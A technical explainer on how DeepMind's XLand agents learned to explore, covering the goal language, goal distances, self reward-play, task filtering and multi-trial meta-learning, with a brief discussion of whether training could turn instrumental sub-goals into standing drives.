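# Exploration on held-out games by agents trained in XLand and similar task spaces

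## Reinforcement learning, exploration and the two DeepMind agents

XLand is a simulated 3D environment that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built to train agents on a very large number of games. A program generates the terrain, scatters coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs over it, and gives each player a goal, such as being near a particular object. DeepMind trained one agent there in 2021 and another, the Adaptive Agent or AdA, in an extended version in 2023, then tested both on games it had kept out of training. Both times, the researchers reported that the agent experimented in unfamiliar games, moving objects around until something worked. It is harder to tell whether this experimenting had become independent of the goals the agents trained on, and stating that question precisely requires some terms.

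### A purple sphere, out of sight

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), the paper on the first agent, includes about the simplest task possible in XLand. A single player gets reward when it is near a purple sphere. The player only has to stand still if it starts next to the sphere, but it has to search if the sphere starts out of sight.

Reward is a number that the environment issues at every timestep, here 1 if the player is near the sphere and 0 if it isn't. An attempt lasts 900 timesteps, about two minutes of play. The return is the total over the attempt, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

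R = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ⁹⁰⁰r₉₀₀

An agent earns no points while searching. Without discounting, one that reaches the sphere at step 200 and stays there earns about 700 points, and one that gets there at step 850 earns about 50.

A policy is a rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into probabilities for its next action. In both DeepMind agents the policy is a neural network, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to raise the policy's expected return. Both agents are also goal-conditioned, meaning the network takes the goal as an input along with the player's first-person view. The same weights therefore produce different behaviour when the goal changes from "be near the purple sphere" to "hold the yellow cube".

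The agent gets a first-person image and some information about what it is holding, but no map. A sphere behind a wall is therefore absent from its input, a limitation researchers call partial observation. To search efficiently, the agent has to remember where it has already looked. The 2021 agent's policy also never received the reward as input. Reward shaped the weights during training, but while playing, the agent had to recognise from the image alone that it was near the sphere.

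Zero-shot testing means putting the agent into a task it never trained on, with its weights frozen and no practice attempts. Success is more impressive the more the test tasks differ from the training tasks, so it matters whether the researchers held out the terrain, the goal, the combination of goals, or the other players.

Searching for the sphere is exploration, meaning action that pays through what it turns up. Exploitation is making use of what the agent has already found. They compete for the same timesteps, which is easiest to see if the agent gets several attempts at the same terrain with the sphere in the same place. (The numbers that follow are invented.) On its first attempt the agent took a long way round and arrived at step 300, so repeating that route is worth 600 points. There is also a corridor it hasn't tried. With probability *p* the corridor is a shortcut that reaches the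 sphere by step 100, for 800 points; otherwise it is a dead end, and the agent arrives at step 500 and gets 400. With *n* attempts left, trying the corridor now gains 200*n* points if it is a shortcut, since every remaining attempt benefits, and loses 200 points once if it isn't. Exploring pays when

200*np* > 200(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 1/(*n* + 1).

On the last attempt, the corridor is worth trying only if its chance of success is above one in two. With five attempts left, any chance above one in six is enough. In this calculation, knowledge of the corridor counts only for the points it later brings in under the agent's goal.

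### Where things are, how the world works, what earns reward

"Exploration" covers several rather different jobs, and a good deal of confusion about these agents comes from running them together. An agent may need to find out:

- Where objects are. This is the sphere behind the wall. The agent has the goal and moves through familiar physics, and lacks only a location.
- How the world works. Suppose the arena holds no purple sphere at the start, and one appears only when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube. If the agent doesn't receive that rule, no amount of looking behind walls will help. It has to bring objects together and watch what happens. The habits of other players belong here too, since from one player's point of view they are part of how the world responds.
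- What earns reward. Now remove the goal from the agent's input. It might find every object in the arena and work out every rule, and still have no idea that being near the purple sphere is what pays. It would have to try things and watch the reward.

Both DeepMind agents received their goal in every task, so neither had to find out what earns reward. The 2021 agent couldn't see its reward, so it had to judge whether its goal currently held, but it could do this by comparing the scene with the description it had been given. An agent without such a description would have a much harder task.

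The distinction matters because exploration is easy to explain when the agent's goal is known. If the goal is "be near the purple sphere" and no sphere is in view, the agent has to look around to find one. This behavior isn't enough evidence that the agent is interested in its surroundings for their own sake.

### Learning to explore

Ordinary reinforcement learning changes weights a little at a time over enormous numbers of steps, so it seems a poor way to get an agent that picks up a hidden rule within a minute. Meta-reinforcement learning gets around this by training the agent across many tasks. This slow training produces a network that can learn quickly in its memory while its weights stay fixed. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), a survey of the route that led to AdA, describes the broader idea as extracting higher-level knowledge and strategies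 from a distribution of distinct but related tasks.

The version that AdA uses comes from two papers of November 2016. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, fed a recurrent network (one that carries an internal state from step to step) its own last action and last reward along with each observation. They let the network keep its internal state through several attempts at the same problem and wiped it before the next problem. They also trained it to maximise reward over the whole series of attempts, and this is where the exploring comes from. A first attempt spent looking around can be worth it if the later attempts go better, exactly as with the corridor. (They called the series a "trial" and each attempt an "episode". The AdA team uses the words the other way round: a trial is one attempt, and an episode is the series.)

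Duan and colleagues' simplest test was the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. With five machines and ten pulls, the trained network averaged 6.7 points, against 5.0 for random choice and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical method with a proof of optimality. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. When they trained the same network to copy the Gittins index, it caught up, so the network could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning hadn't found it. They also tried mazes with a hidden target, where the best strategy is to explore efficiently on the first attempt and go straight to the target on later ones.

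Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, arrived at nearly the same method and called it deep meta-reinforcement learning. They trained a network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then set the learning rate to zero and tested it on new ones. It did better than two standard bandit algorithms and somewhat worse than the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance, because the network could no longer find out which arm earned more reward. The 2021 XLand agent could do without this input only because DeepMind gave it the goal.

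According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a meta-learned agent approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, provided that the network is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum. This policy earns the most reward on average when its starting beliefs match the distribution of training tasks. It explores only while it expects exploring to increase its total reward, so in the ideal case exploration is just a means to reward. Real training falls short of the ideal (the 50-machine bandit is a small example), and any general tendency to explore would have to come from that shortfall or appear on tasks unlike those in training. The theory gives less guidance about such tasks. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) limits its claim of efficient learning to new problems "in or near the training distribution".

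### The 2021 agent and AdA

DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team built the first agent. Its announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), reports that each agent of the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds (a world is a starting layout of terrain, objects and players), for 200 billion training steps. Stooke and colleagues tested the result zero-shot on 11,746 tasks, which combined 1,678 world-game pairs with seven different sets of co-player behaviour each. They held these worlds and games out of training, along with 42 tasks they wrote by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. They claimed that the agent scored at least some reward in every test task that a human could solve, and that it showed general behaviours such as trial-and-error experimentation. DeepMind was cautious about explaining these behaviours,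 and said they often looked accidental even though they occurred consistently.

AdA came from a second DeepMind team with some of the same members. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it by meta-reinforcement learning in XLand 2.0, which adds production rules. When a rule's condition is met, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, some objects vanish and others may appear. Some or all of these rules can be hidden from the player. In training, AdA gets one to six trials per task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. It keeps its memory from one trial to the next and, unlike its predecessor, receives its last reward as an input. The team tested it on 1,000 tasks drawn from the training distribution but excluded from training, and on 58 handwritten probe tasks, 30 for a single player and 28 for two. They compared AdA with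 human players on the single-player probes. They made stronger claims than the earlier paper had, reporting that AdA adapts about as fast as humans and shows "on-the-fly hypothesis-driven exploration". Hypothesis-driven exploration is a stronger claim than experimentation because it implies that the agent picks its actions in order to tell possible rules apart.

What each of these set-ups leaves the agent to find out differs quite a lot:

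| Setting | Where objects are | How the world works | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits in Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues | Nothing to locate | Nothing to learn beyond the payouts | Unknown |
| Mazes in Duan and colleagues | Unknown | Same in every maze | Same in every maze |
| The 2021 XLand agent | Often unknown | Same physics throughout; co-players vary | Supplied as a goal |
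| AdA | Often unknown | Extra rules, sometimes hidden | Supplied as a goal |

Of the two XLand agents, only AdA has new physical rules to discover. The last column poses a problem for anyone hoping to find curiosity unrelated to goals.

### A general tendency, or a means to the goal?

If an agent learned to explore while training on hundreds of thousands of goals and then explores in a game it has never seen, it may have developed a general tendency to explore, or it may still be exploring as a means to the goal it has just been given.

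A good score on the new game can't show whether the agent explores only as a means to reward or has a general tendency to explore, because both predict a good score if exploring helps in that game. A better test is to start the agent right beside the purple sphere, where exploring is useless. An agent that explores only as a means should stay put, because it loses a point for every step spent out of range, while one with a general tendency would wander off anyway. Even this test isn't quite clean, since an agent that can't see its reward might move a little to check that it is near the sphere. Exploring might also be a habit that sets in whenever the agent has no better response, because in training that nearly always helped. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the experimentation they saw could be a fallback of this kind. Such a habit would carry over to new goals and would sometimes appear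 when it was useless, without the agent valuing information for its own sake.

The answer bears on an argument about much more capable systems. Some sub-goals, such as gathering information, acquiring resources and keeping options open, help with almost any final goal. This is usually called instrumental convergence. When one agent is trained on many tasks, pursuing a particular goal earns reward only in the tasks that set it, while pursuing these sub-goals helps earn reward in nearly all of them. Training might therefore turn the sub-goals into drives that persist even when they serve no goal the agent has been given. Exploration is a natural place to look for this effect because it is useful for so many goals and fairly harmless to study in a toy world.

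A goal-conditioned agent arguably doesn't need standing drives, because it gets its goal as an input and can explore when that goal calls for it. Training penalises any further exploring, but only if it includes enough games in which exploring wastes time. A test on new games can reveal a standing drive only if those games differ from the training games in what they reward. If a held-out game rewards nearly the same things as thousands of training games, as it could, exploring there would show very little about independence from trained goals.

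## How XLand defines a goal and the distance between two goals

DeepMind wrote all the goals for the 2021 agent in one small formal language. The language is regular enough that one can count the goals it allows and measure the distance between any two. It allows a huge number of goals, but they are all variations on a single kind of reward, and the measured distance between unrelated goals is sometimes small.

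### From "near" and "hold" to a reward

An atomic predicate is a single relation between two things, true or false at any given moment. Stooke and colleagues used four relations:

- near(a, b): a and b are at most one metre apart.
- see(a, b): if a is a player, b appears in its field of view. If a is an object, an unobstructed line joins the centres of the two.
- on(a, b): a player or an object is touching the top of a floor of a particular colour.
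- hold(a, b): a player is carrying an object.

The things they relate are nine objects (cubes, spheres and pyramids in black, purple and yellow), the coloured floors, and two players, "me" and "opponent". Slabs lie around in the worlds, but no goal mentions them. "Opponent" covers any other player, even a partner with the same goal. Counting near(a, b) and near(b, a) once gives 212 predicates: 18 with hold, 54 with near, 74 with see and 66 with on. (The paper's text mentions five floor colours. Its full list has six, and only six add up to 212.)

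A goal can use any predicate or its negation. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form the goal. The reward in state s is

r(s) = min( Σᵢ Πⱼ φᵢⱼ(s), 1 )

where φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if the j-th predicate of option i is true in that state and 0 if it isn't. The product equals 1 only when every predicate in an option holds. The sum counts how many options hold, and the minimum caps the reward at one point.

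One of the paper's examples has two options:

[hold(me, purple sphere) and near(me, yellow sphere)] or [near(me, yellow sphere) and see(me, opponent) and not hold(opponent, yellow sphere)]

The goal is to carry the purple sphere and stand by the yellow one, or to stand by the yellow sphere with an opponent in view who hasn't picked it up. Suppose the agent is beside the yellow sphere, empty-handed, looking at an empty-handed opponent. The first option gives 0 × 1 = 0 and the second gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so the agent earns a point at this timestep. If it then picks up the purple sphere, both options hold and the sum is 2, but the reward stays at 1. Holding the purple sphere is still useful because the agent will keep earning points if the opponent moves out of sight.

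No player sees anyone else's goal. DeepMind kept the formulas in the automatically generated test games short enough for a person to grasp quickly, with at most three options per goal, three predicates per option, and six different predicates in the whole game.

### Ten to the thirty-seventh games

Stooke and colleagues report that when each goal has three options of three predicates, there are more than 10³⁷ distinct two-player games, composed of more than 10¹⁸ goals. Both figures follow from the 1,565,620 ways to pick three predicates out of 212. A goal takes three such picks, so there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ goals, and a two-player game takes six, so there are about 1.5 × 10³⁷ games.

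This calculation counts some goals more than once, since the same options in a different order make the same goal. Formulas that look unrelated can also give reward in exactly the same states. For example, "see a purple sphere or don't" and "hold a yellow cube or don't" are both always rewarded. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out negated predicates. The paper therefore proves a minimum, assuming that each predicate can be true or false independently of the rest and counting only goals that use no predicate twice. The minimum is about 2 × 10³⁴ games if the paper's round figure of 200 predicates already includes negations, and about 3 × 10⁴⁰ if all 212 listed predicates come with a negation each.

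The large number of goals includes many that differ only slightly. Two goals are distinct if any combination of predicates earns a point under one but not the other, so changing "purple" to "yellow" normally makes a new goal. DeepMind generated many games this way, by swapping colours in an existing one. With three colours for each of three shapes, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways to do it, so one design can account for up to 216 games. That factor explains little of a figure like 10³⁷. Most of the number comes from combining predicates, and the combinations all use the same four relations.

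A large space doesn't guarantee a varied sample. The paper defines a game's competitiveness as the share of situations in which some player doesn't score, counting only situations in which at least one player does. None of 1,000 randomly drawn games was fully competitive. DeepMind had to search for games with the mix of conflict and cooperation it wanted, editing one goal at a time.

### How far apart two goals are

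The distance rests on predicate states. A predicate state is the complete list of which predicates are true and which are false at some moment. The distance between two goals is the share of possible predicate states in which exactly one of them pays:

d(g₁, g₂) = (number of predicate states with r₁ ≠ r₂) / (number of possible predicate states)

Two goals are at distance 0 if they give reward in exactly the same states, and at distance 1 if their rewards differ in every state. Stooke and colleagues introduced the measure mainly to show that the space of games is smooth, meaning that a small edit to a goal has a small effect on the game's other properties. It works reasonably well for that purpose, but it may not be a good measure of how unfamiliar a game is to an agent.

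If we assume for now that all predicates are independent and true half the time, the goals "hold the yellow sphere" and "hold the purple sphere" give four equally likely cases: the player holds neither sphere, only the yellow, only the purple, or both. Exactly one goal is satisfied in the two middle cases, so the distance between the goals is 2/4, or 0.5. Adding a predicate that neither goal mentions doubles both numbers in the fraction, so the distance stays the same. A goal and its negation are at distance 1 because exactly one of them is satisfied in every case.

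Now take two goals with three predicates each, all joined by "and", and no predicate in common. Each goal pays in 1/8 of the states. The first pays without the second in 1/8 × 7/8 of them, and the second without the first in just as many, so the distance is

2 × 1/8 × 7/8 ≈ 0.22.

Two goals that share nothing are therefore less than half as far apart as two goals that differ by one colour, because the measure counts every state in which neither goal is satisfied as agreement, and demanding goals are rarely satisfied. The distance between two goals can never exceed the fraction of states that satisfy the first plus the fraction that satisfy the second. Two three-predicate goals of this kind are at most 0.25 apart, even if they contradict each other, and each is only 0.125 away from a goal that can never be satisfied.

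The table gives more cases under the same assumption. The letters stand for different predicates, and the last column leaves out the states in which neither goal gives a reward.

| First goal | Second goal | Distance | Leaving out states where neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A | not A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | A and B and C | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| A and B and C | A and B and D | 0.13 | 0.67 |
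| A and B and C | D and E and F | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| A and B and C | not A and D and E | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The last column uses the competitiveness formula. The paper applies it to the players of one game, but it works equally well for a training goal and a test goal. The unrelated pair scores 0.93, which is much closer to what one would expect.

XLand's predicates aren't independent, and this can change the distance a lot. If a player can hold only one object at a time, "both spheres" is impossible in the first example. That leaves three cases, and the distance rises to 2/3. But the definition covers all the predicates in XLand, including those for holding the other seven objects. The player then has ten possibilities, nine objects or empty hands, and the goals differ in only two of them, so the distance falls to 0.2. Calculating an exact value would require knowing which of the 2²¹² conceivable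 combinations, about 6.6 × 10⁶³, the simulation can produce.

The paper defines the distance between two games as the average of the distances between each player's goals. Suppose a new game keeps the agent's goal but replaces its co-player's goal with the opposite. The goal distances are 0 for the agent and 1 for the co-player, so the distance between the games is 0.5. The agent may well need new tactics against this co-player, but it earns points in the same states as before.

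### The same distance, different work

The measure also does not account for the world in which the game is played. For example, two goals might both require the black cube to be near the black pyramid and the yellow cube to be near the yellow pyramid, while the first also requires the agent to be near the purple sphere and the second requires it not to be. The distance between these goals is 0.25. But in a world where the cubes and pyramids already sit in the right places and nobody disturbs them, the goals are exact opposites, because they differ only in whether the agent must be near the sphere or away from it.

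This is a case of a general problem with comparing rewards state by state. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders, or far apart and rank them identically. They criticise the L₂ distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. Because XLand's rewards are always 0 or 1, its distance is the squared L₂ distance divided by the number of predicate states. The examples in *STARC* rescale the reward, which XLand doesn't permit, but the choice of world can produce the same reversal.

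STARC proposes a family of distances that are zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. These distances also bound the regret, meaning the reward someone would lose under one function by switching to a policy that the other function rates at least as highly. Calculating them requires information about how actions change the environment, so the distance between two XLand goals would depend on the world. An earlier measure called EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), also has a regret bound but does not use the environment's dynamics. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, STARC reports a correlation with regret of 0.856 for one of its distances and 0.778 for EPIC.

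Even a distance of this sort would be only a partial answer to the question about exploration, because it compares the behaviour that two goals favour, and an agent may be able to use the same skills for both. Holding the yellow sphere and holding the purple sphere call for different behaviour whenever both spheres are around, but both require the agent to look for a sphere, walk over and grab it. DeepMind made the same assumption when it treated colour as having a negligible effect on difficulty and rejected training games that matched a test game after a swap of colours.

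The goals "be near the purple sphere" and "the black cube is near the yellow pyramid" are also 0.5 apart if the predicates are independent, but the second may require the agent to find two objects, pick one up and carry it to the other. An agent that had only learned to walk up to things would fail at it. A distance of 0.5 can therefore mean a change of colour or a skill the agent has never needed. Even a goal at the maximum distance of 1 from a familiar one may be easy to learn, since an agent that can recognise and approach the purple sphere has most of what it needs to avoid it.

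### What "exploration difficulty" measures

Stooke and colleagues define the exploration difficulty of a game as the share of predicate states in which no player earns a point. If predicates were independent and true half the time, one minus this number would be the chance that at least one player is scoring at a given moment. A goal with a difficulty of 0 or 1 is trivial because every policy does equally well at it. DeepMind excluded generated test games in which the agent's own goal was trivial.

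The name suggests a good deal more than the number delivers:

- "Be near the purple sphere", as a single-player game, has a difficulty of 1/2. It is 1/2 if the sphere starts beside the player and 1/2 if it starts behind a wall.
- A cooperative game in which two players have to bring a yellow pyramid and a yellow sphere together is also at 1/2.
- Hide and seek is at 0. Either the seeker sees the hider and earns the point, or it doesn't and the hider earns it. Somebody is always scoring, even if the seeker spends the full two minutes searching in vain.

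A goal with one option of three predicates scores 7/8. Because option length is limited, no non-trivial test goal can score higher on its own if its predicates are independent. In practice, an agent moving at random can have far less than a one in eight chance of making three particular facts true at once.

Some of the printed difficulty values should also be read with care. The paper gives a rock-paper-scissors game played with three spheres a difficulty of 1/4. This is correct if each player holds at most one sphere, because nobody scores in four of the 16 combinations, those where both players are empty-handed or hold the same colour. The paper also gives 1/4 for a one-cube version of capture the flag, but the value would be 1/2 if the predicates were independent.

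The number can still be used to sort games, but it is a poor guide to how much searching or experimenting a player has to do, because that depends on the walls, the starting positions and the other players.

### A point per timestep

Neither the count nor the distance captures how the goals pay, and in this respect all of them are alike. Every goal pays as the purple-sphere task does, a point for each timestep at which its condition holds, whatever happened before. Within these limits the language is complete, since "and", "or" and "not" can pick out any set of predicate states. But many quite ordinary rewards fall outside it. An XLand goal can't pay:

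- once, on arrival, and then nothing for staying;
- for doing things in a certain order, such as touching the cube and then the sphere, unless the order leaves some visible trace in the scene;
- more for three objects gathered than for two;
- a negative amount, as a penalty;
- for visiting somewhere new or finding something out, because predicates describe the scene and have no way of referring to what the agent already knows.

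The last item matters most here because it means the game never rewards exploration directly. A goal such as "see the purple sphere" rewards the agent for looking at the sphere, but it gives the same reward for the five-hundredth look as for the first.

Because the goals share a form, the games also share a basic strategy. The player should usually make the goal's condition true as soon as possible, if it isn't already, and then keep it true. Opponents complicate this, sometimes greatly, but an agent trained on a vast number of such goals practices the same strategy repeatedly. That strategy is also useful for a held-out goal from the same language, however far the goal is from the nearest training goal.

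Predicate-based goals don't require this reward scheme. XLand-MiniGrid, a later gridworld adaptation, keeps goals built on relations like near and hold but gives a single reward at the end of the episode if the goal is met, according to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

DeepMind kept the per-timestep form for AdA but made the goals much simpler. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* defines a goal in XLand 2.0 as one relation or its negation, with no "and" or "or". The team dropped floors from the language and added touching(a, b), which means contact to within a millimetre. Four relations, each with an optional "not", between 12 kinds of object and two players allow at most 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 goals. The paper's figure of more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks comes from combining those goals with production rules and different sets of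 objects. AdA games therefore differ mostly in what the player must do to make the condition true.

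## How training rewarded exploration

XLand's goals reward agents for the state of the scene, never for exploring it, but both DeepMind agents learned to explore anyway. For the 2021 agent, the team temporarily replaced the ordinary reward with a reward for change. For AdA, the team kept the ordinary reward and let the agent play each task several times without resetting its memory. In both projects, the team also filtered the training tasks, which affected how often an agent could score by doing nothing.

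### A reward for changing the score

Ordinary reward caused problems in 2021 partly because the policy couldn't see it. Suppose an agent early in training sees two objects and can't tell whether they are close enough together to satisfy its goal. As a made-up example, say the goal already holds with probability 0.3, and moving the objects clumsily would leave it satisfied with probability 0.1. Leaving the objects alone then earns an average of 0.3 points per timestep and moving them only 0.1, so the agent learns not to touch them. Stooke and colleagues describe this problem more generally, saying that changing the environment risks turning an unseen reward of 1 into 0, which discourages the agent from interacting with the world.

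Their remedy, self reward-play, pays the agent for every switch in its goal:

rₜˢʳᵖ = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

Here rₜ is the ordinary reward, 1 or 0. The agent earns a point when its goal becomes satisfied, another when it undoes the goal, and so on without a reset. In the example, leaving the objects alone now earns nothing, so the agent no longer has a reason to be cautious when it's unsure. Reshuffling has a 0.34 chance of earning a point, because it can break a satisfied goal (0.3 × 0.9) or satisfy an unsatisfied one (0.7 × 0.1).

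The method also sets the discount to zero at each switch, so later rewards don't count towards the actions that led to it. If the next switch is T steps away, the agent's current state has a value of about γᵀ. DeepMind used γ = 0.99, so this value is 0.90 when the switch is 10 steps away and 0.37 when it is 100 steps away. The agent learns to bring about the next switch as fast as it can and gains nothing by preparing for the one after.

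While the goal is unsatisfied, this is closer to the ordinary objective than it looks. An agent that satisfies its goal after T steps and keeps it satisfied earns

γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + γᵀ⁺² + … ≈ γᵀ / (1 − γ) = 100γᵀ

in ordinary reward, provided plenty of time remains. That is just the self reward-play value multiplied by 100, so both rewards favour the fastest route to the goal. They differ once the goal holds, when ordinary reward favours leaving things alone and self reward-play favours undoing them.

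Self reward-play is also still tied to the agent's current goal, so moving a purple cube earns nothing if the goal concerns a yellow sphere. Once the agent has found the sphere, it can collect points by stepping back and forth across the one-metre line between "near" and "not near", which requires little exploration. Most of the searching therefore happens before the first switch between the two.

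DeepMind trained five generations of agents, each a population learning in parallel, and used self reward-play in the first two. In those two generations, it also used population-based training to select for participation, the share of tasks on which an agent earns any reward. This method periodically replaces a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one and randomly changes some of the copy's training settings. After two generations, the best agent reached 91% participation on the test set. The final agent reached 95%, including every test task that humans can solve.

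Participation was therefore already close to the final agent's level before ordinary reward returned. Participation is a generous measure, since a single rewarded timestep is enough, even if the goal already held when play began. Skill was still much lower. The team scored each agent relative to the best result it could estimate for each game, and on the weakest tenth of games the second-generation agent got 23% or less, compared with 82% or less for the final agent.

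To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team trained new agents from scratch. Agents trained with the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Removing the task filter, the zero discount and self reward-play in turn significantly reduced participation, and an agent trained with none of them learned no meaningful policy. These results are good evidence for the combination but weaker evidence for self reward-play on its own, because an agent without the filter also spends much of its training on tasks that are too hard for it to learn from.

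### What the teacher passed on

From the third generation on, the agents trained on ordinary reward. They had help from distillation, a method in which a new network (the student) learns partly by imitating an older one (the teacher), here the best agent of the previous generation. The student did the playing. At each step the training process compared its action probabilities with those the teacher would have given in the same situation, and added a penalty:

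loss = (1 − rₜ₋₁) × KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. If the only choice is whether to grab an object, and the teacher grabs it with probability 0.8 and the student with probability 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19.

The factor in front switches the penalty off whenever the previous step brought reward, so the student imitates the teacher only while its goal is unsatisfied. Stooke and colleagues, who call this exploration distillation, wanted the teacher to help the student explore without turning it into a replica. The switch makes particular sense for the third generation, whose teacher had trained on self reward-play. That teacher pursues the same goal as the student until the goal is satisfied, but has then learned to undo it. If the student copied that, it would lose a point per timestep.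 With the switch, the student learned searching and carrying from the teacher and was free to learn from ordinary reward what to do after success.

This penalty had a weight of 4 for the first 4 billion steps of each generation after the first, and then DeepMind turned it off. The final generation trained for at least 120 billion steps, so imitation covered only about the first 3% of them. Any searching the agent inherited had to persist through the remaining steps, when it trained on ordinary reward. It could persist because it led to goals, or because too few training tasks penalised it.

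### Which tasks reached the agent

Most randomly drawn tasks are too easy or too hard to be much use for training. Both projects therefore tried out each new task before training on it, with ten runs of the agent and ten of a control policy that makes no attempt to play well. The 2021 control picked its actions at random. One of AdA's two methods, called no-op filtering, used a control that did nothing at all. A task had to pass every test in its column:

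| Test | 2021 filter, starting values | AdA's no-op filter |
|---|---|---|
| The control doesn't do too well | Average return below a limit of 0 | No run above 110% of the trial length |
| The agent doesn't do too well | Not above 375 of 900 points in all ten runs | At 40% of the trial length or more in at most five runs |
| The agent differs from the control | Better by more than 7.5 points in at least one run | Better by 1% of the trial length in at least one run, or worse by 1% in at least three |
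| The agent's scores vary | No such test | By at least 1% of the trial length |

The first row affects whether an agent can earn reward by doing nothing, and both of its entries are odd. In 2021 the random policy's average return had to be below 0. Returns are never negative, so this rule would reject every task if taken literally. The software presumably accepted 0, in which case the random policy had to score nothing in all ten runs. That excludes practically every task whose goal is already met at the start, since even a random player collects a point or two before its actions undo the goal. Doing nothing would therefore rarely have earned reward at the beginning of training.

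That may have changed, because population-based training also adjusted the thresholds. It raised or lowered the limit on the random policy's score in steps of 7.5 points, within a range of 0 to 900. For example, in a task that starts right beside the purple sphere, a random player might earn 40 points before wandering off, while a motionless one earns all 900. With a limit above 40, the task passes the first test. But once the agent has learned to stand still, it scores above 375 in every run, and the task fails the second test unless that threshold has changed too. The task could therefore teach the agent to stay put only until the agent had learned to do so.

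Every task in which the agent succeeded rewarded inaction once the goal was met. The 2021 filter removed many tasks in which exploring was useless from the first step, but it couldn't prevent the loss of reward from continuing to explore after success. In a setup like the third generation's, training without the filter cut the score on the weakest tenth of games by about 65%.

For AdA, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* gives a limit on the do-nothing policy's score of 110% of the trial length. A player can earn at most one point per timestep, so if scores and lengths count the same steps, no score can exceed 100% and the test never rejects a task. The third test admits tasks on which the agent does worse than it would by doing nothing. For example, if a goal is already met at the start and the agent keeps undoing it, the task stays available until the agent leaves the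 goal undisturbed in more than half of its runs.

Many of AdA's training tasks may have rewarded doing nothing. The program that generated them picked a goal, optionally negated it, and then built a chain of one to four production rules that must fire to create the objects in the goal. If the goal is to hold a black cube and none exists yet, an agent that does nothing gets no reward. But if that goal is negated, the same agent presumably gets full reward, assuming XLand treats a relation to a missing object as false.

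The main AdA agents didn't use the no-op filter, however. DeepMind used it for many of the comparison experiments and trained the main agents with prioritised level replay. This method keeps an archive, here of up to 1,000 tasks, and ranks them by how badly the agent predicts its own future reward. The error at each step is

|rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − vₜ|

where vₜ is the agent's estimate, at step t, of the discounted reward still to come. If the estimate is 20 and jumps to 30 when a rule fires, the error is about 10. The team averaged the errors over the last trial only, because in earlier trials a large error may just mean that the agent is exploring. One draw in five came from the archive and trained the agent. The other four tested new tasks, which entered the archive if their error was higher than the lowest one there.

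This procedure does not compare the agent with a passive player. If the agent reliably earns the maximum reward by standing still, it predicts its reward well, so the task drops out of the archive. If it still occasionally spoils the goal, the task may stay. Both of AdA's methods therefore removed tasks that the agent had mastered, whether by acting or by standing still. Both also did much better than sampling tasks uniformly at random, and prioritised level replay did better than the other method at larger numbers of trials.

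AdA's tasks penalised careless exploration too. The generator added up to ten distractor objects, along with dead-end rules that turn objects, sometimes ones the player needs, into distractors. Triggering a dead-end rule can make the goal unreachable for the rest of the trial. The team included these rules to discourage the agent from triggering every rule it could. But the objects reset at the start of the next trial, so the mistake ruins at most one trial, and the agent's memory of it carries over.

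### Exploring now for later trials

No generation of AdA received a bonus for exploring. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that the team used neither population-based training nor shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide an agent towards its goal. AdA imitated a smaller teacher for its first 4 billion steps, but the teacher had learned from the same ordinary reward. The learning algorithm mixed some uniform randomness into the policy as a regulariser. This would vary individual actions but wouldn't by itself produce an organised search.

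Repeated trials allowed training to reward AdA for exploring. Memory and credit both carried over from one trial to the next, so an action in the first of six trials could earn credit for points scored in the last.

Suppose a player knows a solution that pays 0.4 per trial, in whatever unit, and sees another that it has never tried. With probability 0.2 the untried one pays 1 in every trial, and otherwise it always pays 0. Trying it in the first trial earns 0.2 on average. In each later trial the player repeats it if it worked and goes back to the known solution if it didn't, which is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. Over k trials this makes

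0.2 + 0.52(k − 1) = 0.52k − 0.32

against 0.4k for a player that never experiments. With two trials, experimenting loses by 0.72 to 0.80. With three it wins by 1.24 to 1.20, and with six by 2.80 to 2.40. If the player forgot everything between trials, it would never be worth it.

Discounting can reverse this result. Trying the new solution costs 0.2 in the first trial and gains 0.12 in each later one. If a reward loses a factor δ for each trial of delay, experimenting over six trials pays only when

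0.12(δ + δ² + δ³ + δ⁴ + δ⁵) > 0.2,

which requires δ to be above about 0.65. AdA's trials last between 75 and 300 timesteps, so the discount per timestep has to be above 0.994 for the shortest trials and 0.9986 for the longest. At 0.99, the 2021 agent's value, δ would be 0.47 even for the shortest, and the player should stick with what it knows however many trials remain. Whether training over several trials rewards costly exploration can thus depend on the third decimal place of a setting.

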